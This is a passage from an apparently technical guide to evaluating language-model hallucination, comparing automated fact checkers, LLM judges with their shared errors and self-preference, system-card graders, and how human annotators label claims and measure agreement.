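A claim taken out of context may be impossible to check. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which does not identify the film. Extraction can also change a claim's meaning. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer which warned that people crossing a rainforest face unpredictable weather, which can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and labelled it unsupported. Such errors cause false alarms, probably more often for a model that writes long, connected sentences than for one that writes short, separate ones.

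SAFE's relevance filter is meant to stop a model from getting credit for true statements that do not answer the question. When Song and colleagues tried it on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant, and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied, and left the filter out of their own checker.

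Training can create the problem, though. The model described earlier that answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law would do well on VeriScore, which has no relevance filter. Counting or excluding irrelevant claims can also change a comparison considerably. In Min and colleagues' human labels, 14.8% of PerplexityAI's claims were irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results. The published scores count such claims as unsupported. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's precision to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, widening the gap from 13 points to about 21.

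### Finding evidence

A checker cannot support a claim if the source it searches lacks the evidence. FActScore rejects the statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* when it appears in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not say so, although the film's page does.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem for rare subjects. In Min and colleagues' human-labelled data, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest. Much of that drop is probably real, since models know less about obscure people, but the annotators could only use Wikipedia, which also has less on them. Giving every model the same list of people does not fully solve the problem, because one model may still mention more obscure facts about them than another.

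Web search covers more material but still leaves many claims unsettled. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims from several kinds of answer, using the search results that VeriScore retrieves. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, usually because they did not mention some part of the claim. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample had not been shown to be false. When Song and colleagues examined 15 of the inconclusive claims more closely, the full web pages confirmed only one, and two were too vague to check. Further searching weakly contradicted one of the remaining 12 and settled none of the others.

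They also found that supported claims tend to resemble encyclopedia entries, while claims about causes, influence or reputation often go unconfirmed. For example, search results may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and that he is famous for martial arts, but not that the win secured his reputation. If training makes a model list facts instead of explaining how they connect, its measured hallucination rate can fall even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

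Retrieving more results does not necessarily help. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ElementCheck*, with GPT-4o-mini as the labelling model. With ten search results per sentence, their checker caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. With twenty it caught 11%, perhaps because irrelevant results distracted the model. When they kept ten results but added a second search aimed at the uncertain parts of a sentence, the checker caught 52%.

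### Labelling claims

The older checkers let many unsupported claims through. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested them on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of long answers whose claims people had labelled. FActScore missed 47% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. Youden's J can be no higher than one minus the miss rate, so VeriScore's J was at most 0.5 and SAFE's at most 0.34. If its error rates were the same before and after training, VeriScore would measure a true ten-point fall in the share of unsupported claims as five points or less. These figures cover only claims that the researchers could match to a similarly worded one in the human list.

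Retrieval may reduce misses but raise more false alarms. All three checkers ran on GPT-4.1 in this test. Without search, GPT-4.1 missed 61% of unsupported claims, more than VeriScore did. Yet its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, was higher (70.7% against 60.9%). VeriScore probably scored lower because it rejected claims that people had accepted, although the two methods also extracted different claims.

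Changing the labelling model can change the size of a gain even when the ranking stays the same. Min and colleagues recommend two versions of FActScore. In the first, ChatGPT labels claims using retrieved passages. The second uses a version of LLaMA 7B with the retrieved passages and adds a test of how likely the claim's words are, given Wikipedia. When humans labelled the claims, PerplexityAI scored 13.2 points higher than ChatGPT. The lead was 7.2 points with the first version and only 2.9 with the second, because the second underrated PerplexityAI by almost ten points. Min and colleagues advise running both versions on any new model.

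### From labels to a score

To take account of how much an answer says, VeriScore combines precision with a form of recall, in a measure called F1@K that it takes from SAFE. Let $C$ be the number of claims extracted from an answer, $S$ the number supported, $P=S/C$ the precision, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Then

$$R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

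VeriScore is the average score over all prompts, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each type of prompt. This was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. With K at 26, the four-claim biography of Lindqvist would score only 0.20.

If an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

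$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{C+K}$$

Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.5, any claim with more than a 25% chance of being supported raises the expected score, so F1@K can reward a model for adding claims that are probably false. Once the answer has K supported claims, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there.

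The gains in the opening table depend on whether they are measured by precision or F1@K. If we treat the average biography there as a single answer and set K to 26, F1@K is about 0.31 for the base model, 0.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.47 after DPO. The gain from fine-tuning shrinks from more than ten points of precision to about four points of F1@K, because the fine-tuned model mostly produced fewer claims. The gain from DPO remains about 11 points.

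Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours long answers. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while the November version wrote fewer than nine and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

Abstention has an even larger effect. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore as its main measure on five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 65.6 to 30.2 after training to abstain when uncertain. FActScore, which ignores refusals, might have shown an improvement. VeriScore also labelled the training data for the paper's own method, so the same tool provided the training feedback and scored the results.

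The first section attributed the lower precision of longer answers to the model running out of reliable facts. Min and colleagues had suggested another cause, that early errors lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put false details into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and let the model continue. The first sentence's precision fell from 97% to 83%, but the precision of the rest stayed at about 91%, so early errors seem to have little effect on later ones. The checker could also cause some of the drop in precision, since the facts left until last may be harder for it to find.

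### Newer checkers and what they agree with

VeriFastScore is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that extracts and labels all the claims in an answer at once. The VeriFastScore paper reports that it was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, although the average times listed imply a factor of about 4.5. It was trained on VeriScore's labels and tested mainly against VeriScore. The correlation between the two scores was 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. Those models varied widely in quality, so the second correlation does not show that VeriFastScore can measure the difference between two versions of one model, which may be only a few points. Of the claims VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 18% a different one, and it missed 15%. The first author reviewed all 401 claims in the human check.

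BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' checker, first tries the Wikipedia page that FActScore would use. If the page does not support a claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs one Google search. It costs about seven cents per answer and takes seven minutes, roughly a seventh of SAFE's cost and a quarter of its time. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and BAFE agreed with the majority on 89.3% of them. SAFE agreed on 84.5% and FActScore on 70.0%. The Google search should reduce false alarms, but it also gives BAFE a second opportunity to mark a false claim as supported.

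When most claims are supported, a checker can agree with the reference labels often and still miss most unsupported claims. The version of Wang and colleagues' checker that caught only 16% of unsupported sentences still agreed with the labels 79% of the time, because it accepted almost everything. Its J was only 0.11. Zhao and colleagues do not report BAFE's miss rate separately, so its 89.3% agreement is not enough to tell how well it would measure a training gain.

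ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues' finished checker, avoids splitting every sentence into claims. It draws a graph of the people, places and other things in a sentence, linked by the connections the sentence states. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three steps apart, ElementCheck labels the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks the connections separately and searches again for any it cannot settle. Wang and colleagues tested it on sentences whose labels came from human-labelled claims in FaStFact-Bench, which GPT-5.1 had matched to the sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third checker all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well. ElementCheck did better when they also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from unconfirmed ones.

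EAVer, published in September 2026, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. The best version needed about three searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore. It missed 36% of unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench, about the same as VeriFastScore, but had a higher macro-F1 (74.1% against 65.0%).

The table separates agreement with people from agreement with another checker. It gives J for sentences, calculated as (2 × published balanced accuracy) − 1.

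| Checker | Against labels from people | Against another checker |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% agreement on biographies; 47% miss rate on FaStFact-Bench | – |
| SAFE | 84.5% agreement on biographies; 66% miss rate on FaStFact-Bench | – |
| VeriScore | 50% miss rate on FaStFact-Bench; J of 0.49 on sentences | – |
| VeriFastScore | 36% miss rate on FaStFact-Bench | Correlation with VeriScore of 0.80 per answer and 0.94 per model |
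| BAFE | 89.3% agreement on biographies | – |
| ElementCheck | J of 0.48 on sentences | – |
| EAVer | 36% miss rate on FaStFact-Bench | – |

A checker's labels may change from one version to the next. Zheng and colleagues also used a test set that VeriScore had labelled in an earlier study. When they reran VeriScore with GPT-4.1, it passed 55% of the claims that the earlier run had labelled unsupported. Results from two papers are therefore hard to compare even when both used VeriScore. Anyone comparing training methods should rescore all the models with the same labelling model and in the same period.

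### Which checker to use and what to publish

The type of prompt should guide the choice.

| Prompts | Suggested checker | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of people with detailed Wikipedia pages | BAFE, with FActScore added only for comparison with older results | Misses that a high agreement rate hides |
| Questions that mix facts with advice or opinion | VeriScore, with precision and F1@K reported separately | Treating unconfirmed claims as false |
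| Explanations in which the facts depend on one another | ElementCheck | Sentences it leaves unchecked |
| Many checkpoints or thousands of answers | VeriFastScore for a first look, then a slower checker on the final models | Mistakes copied from VeriScore |
| Obscure people or specialist subjects | People with access to good sources | Cost, and errors by annotators |
| Answers based on a supplied document | None of these, since the document is the standard | A true claim passing although the document does not support it |

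If one of these checkers supplied the training feedback, the final comparison needs a different scorer. If training might have taught a model to pad its answers, it helps to publish scores both with and without a filter such as CORE. If training might have taught the model to drift off topic, someone should read a sample of answers from each version.

Besides precision, the abstention rate and the average number of claims, a paper should publish these figures for every model:

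- the average number of claims per answer that any filter removed
- the average number of supported claims per prompt, counting a refusal as zero
- the number of unsupported claims that the evidence contradicts, and the number it merely fails to confirm
- the value of K, if the paper uses F1@K, which should be fixed in advance and the same for every model

The number of supported claims per prompt is especially useful because both shorter answers and refusals lower it. If precision rises and this number doesn't fall, the model is probably making fewer unsupported claims without losing correct ones, unless it has started padding its answers with obvious facts. If the number does fall, at least part of the gain in precision may come from the model saying less.

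## Choosing an LLM judge

An LLM judge can replace the several steps of a fact checker with a single prompt containing a question, an answer and an instruction to label the answer correct or incorrect. The judge's error rate depends heavily on what else the prompt contains.

| The judge receives | What it has to do | Typical source of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | Decide whether two answers mean the same thing | Borderline matches, and claims that the reference doesn't cover |
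| A source document | Find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim | Overlooked details, and claims that are true but not in the document |
| Web search | Choose what to look up, then weigh the results | Missing or unreliable pages, and searches it never runs |
| Nothing more | Know the truth already | False beliefs that it shares with the model it grades |

The judge relies more on its own knowledge with each row. Suppose a model writes that a locomotive entered service in 1939. A judge given 1949 as the reference answer can reject this without knowing anything about trains. With a document, the judge has to find the date and make sure it refers to the same locomotive. With web search, it also has to decide which pages to believe. With none of these, it has to remember the date. If it learned the wrong date from the same websites as the model it is grading, it will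 accept the claim.

A judge's own knowledge can also mislead it when it has a document. In the earlier example of the Olympics on Mars, a judge may accept "Paris" simply because it is true.

### How much a reference answer helps

LLM judges make few mistakes when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judges, made by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, with the verified answers provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst was right 92.7% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated, because when at least 90% of the judges agreed, their majority verdict was used as the correct label. People labelled only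 the remaining 47 items.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. On the 124 items where the judges almost all agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was too strict and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was too lenient. If a model is wrong on 30% of questions, a judge that is 96.5% accurate and errs only by accepting wrong answers will measure an error rate of 26.5%. An equally accurate judge that errs only by rejecting right answers will measure 33.5%. A paper that used the strict judge for its baseline and the lenient one for its new model could report a seven-point gain even if training changed nothing.

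A reference answer also covers only part of a long response. For its image questions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a list of facts that people wrote for each image. A judge checked whether the response contradicted those facts, and also whether it contradicted the image or common knowledge. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 22% of the responses that contained a contradiction and wrongly flagged 18% of the others, which gives a J of about 0.61.

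By contrast, the judges described in earlier sections that had no evidence ranked systems in the wrong order or missed most unsupported claims. These experiments used different tasks, so their error rates don't show exactly how much each kind of evidence helps. The results suggest using reference answers wherever a benchmark has them, and treating the verdict of a judge without evidence on obscure facts as little better than a second opinion from a similar model.

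### When the judge believes the same falsehood

A judge without evidence would be less of a problem if its false beliefs were unrelated to those of the model it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same errors, using the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

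| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement on wrong answers | Agreement expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some pairs were much closer. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong. In several cases, judges overrated models from their own provider by a particularly large amount.

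A short formula describes both effects. Let $w$ be the share of questions that the judge and the model both get wrong, $g$ the rate at which they agree on those questions, and $u$ the share that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. Then

$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = gw - u$$

The table applies this to an invented judge that is wrong on 20% of questions.

| Model | True error rate | Both wrong ($w$) | Only the judge wrong ($u$) | Agreement when both are wrong ($g$) | Judged error rate |
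|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 16% | 4% | 60% | 34.4% |
| After training that improves accuracy | 10% | 8% | 12% | 60% | 17.2% |
| After training that only makes its mistakes more like the judge's | 40% | 16% | 4% | 90% | 29.6% |

If training raises true accuracy by 30 points, the judge measures a gain of only about 17. The measured score can also rise by almost five points without any answer becoming more accurate, if training makes the model repeat more of the judge's mistakes. This could happen if the judge or a closely related model wrote the training examples or chose between answers, which is one form of preference leakage.

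Choosing a judge from another company reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In a regression on the HELM data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs, but the fitted agreement rate was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8. A strong judge is therefore especially likely to share a strong model's false beliefs, even when the two come from different companies.

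The judge in this experiment relies entirely on its own answers. Evidence can reduce that reliance, because a judge that reads the right page has less need to use its own answers. Multiple-choice questions also limit the ways a response can be wrong, so the agreement rates do not carry over directly to biographies or medical advice.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because the judge wrote it. It is different from sharing a false belief with the model being scored. Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may be right to prefer its own answers.

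*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

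Question difficulty, as well as bias, could explain the 86%. A model usually gets a question wrong because it finds the question hard, and a judge that cannot solve a problem may prefer a wrong solution whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favored the replacement just as much, authorship could not explain the preference. Across 37,448 queries, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

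| Task | Judge | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | +20 points |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | −4 points |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | +19 points |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | +23 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | +9 points |
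| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47% | −23 points |

The judges' bias towards their own wrong answers persisted most on factual questions. It was still significant for seven of the eleven judges on MMLU and all three on TruthfulQA. The samples are small, with only 50 to 60 MMLU questions for each of the two large judges. On summaries, the judges preferred other models' bad work to their own, although a language model supplied the ground-truth labels there.

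These experiments asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas hallucination scorers usually judge one claim at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied a format closer to claim labelling. Twelve models judged whether an output met specific criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated the miss rate, which is the share of failures the judge wrongly passed, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for those of unrelated models.

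On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but significantly so for only two, at 1.08 and 1.30. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure is less alarming than it looks because the model judged 97% of all the tests correctly. It therefore rarely passed other models' failures, so even a modest miss rate on its own failures gives a large ratio. Its own failures may also involve the problems it does not understand. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio itself compares failures on different tests.

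A ratio doesn't show how much a result will change until we convert it into percentage points. If a judge misses 20% of other models' hallucinations and 30% of its own, the ratio is 1.5. When its own model and another model both hallucinate on 30% of claims, the judge will make its own look three percentage points better.

The best way to reduce a judge's misses depends on their cause. If the judge favours its own writing, replacing it with a model from another family should help. If the question is too hard for it, an equally capable replacement will fail too, and the judge needs evidence or a reference answer. Studies disagree about whether more reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often after writing out their reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they controlled for difficulty, and some Qwen judges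 got worse. Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from greater reasoning effort on IFEval.

The versions in a comparison of training methods usually all start from the same base model. A Llama judge may favour every version of a Llama model, but if it favours them equally, the preference does not create a gain. A judge that resembles the trained version more than the original is a more serious problem, as in the last row of the invented example above.

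### How Google's FACTS judges compare with people

Google is unusually open about the mistakes that judges make in its FACTS benchmarks. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and a request, such as to summarize it. A response counts as grounded only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

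Three judges from different companies labelled each response, and the score is the average of the three judges' acceptance rates. The judges also rejected responses that avoided the question. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be grounded, but it does not explain why revenue fell. This rule stops a training method from raising its score by making a model's responses vague.

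For the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. People labelled about 400 responses to test the first set of judges and 320 to test the second. The table converts the published results into error rates, where a miss is an ungrounded response that the judge accepted.

| Version | Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
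| 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 0.38 |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 0.51 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% | 0.32 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 32% | 27% | 0.40 |

These error rates are high for judges that were given the document. The average J is 0.44 in the first version and 0.36 in the second, so if the error rates were the same for every model, the second panel would measure a true ten-point gain as less than four points. A perfectly grounded model would score about 78%, and the leading model scored 74.2%. The miss rates are uncertain by about 12 points either way, because each human-labelled set contained fewer than 70 ungrounded responses.

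The two test sets differ, so the lower J does not mean that the newer judges are worse. The three old judges missed an average of 76% of the ungrounded responses when Cheng and colleagues ran them on the new set with the old prompt. The newer responses may contain subtler mistakes. Whatever the reason, a judge's published error rates may be out of date when a new generation of models arrives.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In the second test set, GPT-5 missed 72% of the ungrounded responses under the old prompt and 32% under a slightly modified one, but false alarms rose from 7% to 27%. In the first test set, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded responses under one prompt. It still agreed with people 84% of the time because most responses were grounded, but its J was almost zero.

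Both FACTS papers chose prompts by macro-F1, which is not always the best measure for comparing models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt with a J of 0.44 over one with a J of 0.57 because the first had a slightly higher macro-F1. The rejected prompt would have preserved more of a true difference between models, but with twice as many false alarms. A researcher who wants to measure a training gain should choose the prompt by J, then check that the error rates are similar before and after training.

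Two other parts of the leaderboard each use a single Google model as the judge. FACTS Parametric asks short factual questions without web access, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with a reference that people have verified. The two highest scores went to Google models, Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4% and the judge itself with 63.2%. Cheng and colleagues compared this judge with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and found the same ranking. They describe the judge's accuracy as high but give no rate of agreement with people. For FACTS Search, where models can use the web, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares answers with references, and the description of this judge includes no human check.

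The reference answers make favouritism less likely in both cases, though Google's models also influenced the choice of questions. Cheng and colleagues kept a Parametric question only if five open models had all failed it and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, had found an answer that Wikipedia supported. This filter might help Gemini models. For Search, they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which might hurt Gemini models.

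On the grounding benchmark, the four highest scores belong to models from Google and OpenAI, the two companies that supplied the judges. Those models may be better, and other OpenAI models did badly, including o3 with 36.2%. The scores alone don't show whether the judges favoured models from their own companies.

### Graders in the laboratories' system cards

System cards, the reports that laboratories publish about new models, often contain the most widely quoted hallucination figures. The main test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The section does not name the grader, so readers cannot tell whether it was an OpenAI model,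 and it does not mention comparing the grades with human judgments.

The choice of conversations could inflate this gain even if the grader were perfect. An earlier model failed in these conversations, so a new model may do better simply because it makes different mistakes. If GPT-5.6 Sol produced some of the reported errors, the conversations were partly chosen for its failures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are higher than in normal use, but the comparison could still be biased. A fairer test would also include conversations chosen without regard to whether any model had failed.

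OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detail about its grader. A language model with web access looked for errors, and people who independently checked the claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. We still cannot tell from a single agreement rate whether the grader was equally strict with the old and new models.

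Anthropic's factual tests give the grader an easier job than judging a long response, because matching a short answer to a known one leaves less room for the grader's own beliefs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three sets of factual questions that the model answers without web access. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main score is the share correct minus the share incorrect. On one set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was uncertain on 12.9%, which leaves 27% incorrect and a net score of about 33.

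The net score can hide changes in how often a model guesses. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Whether this is progress depends on whether one counts correct answers or false statements, so the share of incorrect answers should appear beside the net score.

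Human checks are often missing outside the laboratories too. An analysis of text-generation research, cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that fewer than 8% of studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### When a panel of judges helps

Combining several judges can remove mistakes that only one of them makes. If three judges each miss a share $b$ of hallucinations, and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses

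$$3b^2 - 2b^3$$

If each judge misses 20%, the panel's majority vote misses about 10%. But if each judge misses 60%, the panel misses 65%, because the majority is usually wrong.

Majority voting helps less when judges make the same errors. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of hallucinations, and 20% of all hallucinations are common misconceptions that every judge marks as correct. Each judge independently misses 12.5% of the rest. A majority vote then misses about 23% of all hallucinations, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring this below 20%. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found suggest that this minimum may be higher for strong models, even when they come from different companies.

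How the panel combines its verdicts also matters. The FACTS score averages the judges' results, so its miss rate is the average of theirs. Averaging can balance a lenient judge against a strict one, but it does not let two judges outvote the third. If the three judges in the first version of FACTS Grounding had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have raised J from 0.44 to about 0.55. About three quarters of that improvement would have come from fewer false alarms, as the miss rate would have fallen only from 45% to 42%.

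Balancing lenient and strict judges improves the estimate of a single model's hallucination rate more than it improves a comparison between two versions of a model. A lenient judge with the same error rates on both versions already shows correctly which one hallucinates less. A panel of judges helps the comparison when one judge favours the trained version and the others do not.

In Pombal and colleagues' experiment on IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as each judge alone. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety, so adding a weak judge from an unrelated company is a poor way to make a panel more independent.

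Before paying for a panel, a researcher can run the candidate judges on a few hundred known hallucinations, drawn from each version of the model, and count how many they all miss. A majority vote is worth the cost if the judges miss different ones, but if they mostly miss the same ones, the money is better spent on reference answers, documents or human annotators.

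## Choosing and instructing human annotators

Researchers usually measure fact checkers and LLM judges against human labels, but annotators miss hallucinations too. How many they miss depends on the instructions, evidence and time they get.

### What annotators do

In the biography study by Min and colleagues, one group of annotators corrected a language model's draft list of claims, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, compared each claim with English Wikipedia. Each task contained three biographies of the same person, one from each model, so an annotator's strictness applied to all three models.

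The instructions have to name the source that annotators check claims against, because the choice of source can change the label. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that had been labelled unsupported, and found support for three. The instructions also need to tell annotators not to rely on memory. The medical guidelines in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) require at least one trusted reference even when the annotator already knows the subject, and let annotators skip an answer they cannot judge after searching.

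Annotators should have at least four labels. The table shows them applied to the fictional botanist from the section on fact checkers, with her Wikipedia page as the source.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source states or clearly implies the claim | She is a botanist |
| False | The source contradicts the claim | She was born in 1951 (the page gives 1953) |
| Not supported | The source neither confirms nor contradicts the claim | The garden opened in 1912 |
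| Cannot tell | The claim is too vague or subjective, the evidence conflicts, or the annotator lacks the knowledge to judge | Her warmth inspired a generation |

If a study merges the labels "false" and "not supported", they cannot be separated later. Both count as hallucinations when the task is to summarize a document. But if the question is whether the model tells the truth about the world, only "false" establishes an error, and "not supported" means that someone should search further.

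Min and colleagues used a single "not supported" label, then examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that had received it. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Another seven concerned something the page would probably have mentioned if it were true, five were subjective, and annotators had mislabeled three. Training that only stopped the model from making subjective remarks would lower the "not supported" figure without removing any false claims.

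Without a "cannot tell" option, annotators have to guess when they are unsure, and a confident tone may influence their guess. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) gives annotators separate categories for incorrect, uncheckable and misleading statements.

Annotators also need a rule for wrong answers given with uncertainty. The guidelines in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, and as an ordinary error if the model expresses uncertainty. Under that rule, a model could lower its hallucination rate by adding "I'm not sure" to the same wrong answers.

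### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label most claims as supported will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the share of claims on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two annotators label 100 claims from a model's output before training and 100 from its output after training.

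| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "supported" | 70 | 86 |
| Both choose "unsupported" | 18 | 2 |
| Only the first chooses "unsupported" | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second chooses "unsupported" | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 63.5% | 85.3% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Before training, each annotator calls 76% of the claims supported, so chance agreement is 0.76² + 0.24², or 63.5%. After training, the annotators disagree just as often, but kappa falls sharply because there are few unsupported claims left to agree on. This also happens with real data. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because almost every label was "correct".

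A low kappa after successful training therefore doesn't prove that the annotators got worse. It's still a warning, since in the example they agree on only two of the 14 claims that either flagged. Publishing the four counts for each model lets readers see both facts.

Annotator agreement can differ between models for other reasons. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), pairs of annotators labelled the claims in ten biographies each from Llama-13b-chat and Tulu-v2-13b-dpo. They agreed on 74% of the Llama claims and 85% of the Tulu claims. In *Halluscoring 2026*, the two annotators worked with verified answers and evidence, and reached a kappa of at least 0.94 on each of 17 models.

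Annotators can disagree without either of them making a mistake. Min and colleagues traced about a fifth of their annotators' disagreements to carelessness. Most of the others involved claims that people could reasonably read in two ways, such as whether an actor who produced one music video "was a producer". Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two annotators can believe the same falsehood.

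### Assertive wording hides factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone affects annotators. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers read two responses at a time and marked whether each contained any of seven kinds of error. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues carefully labelled a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

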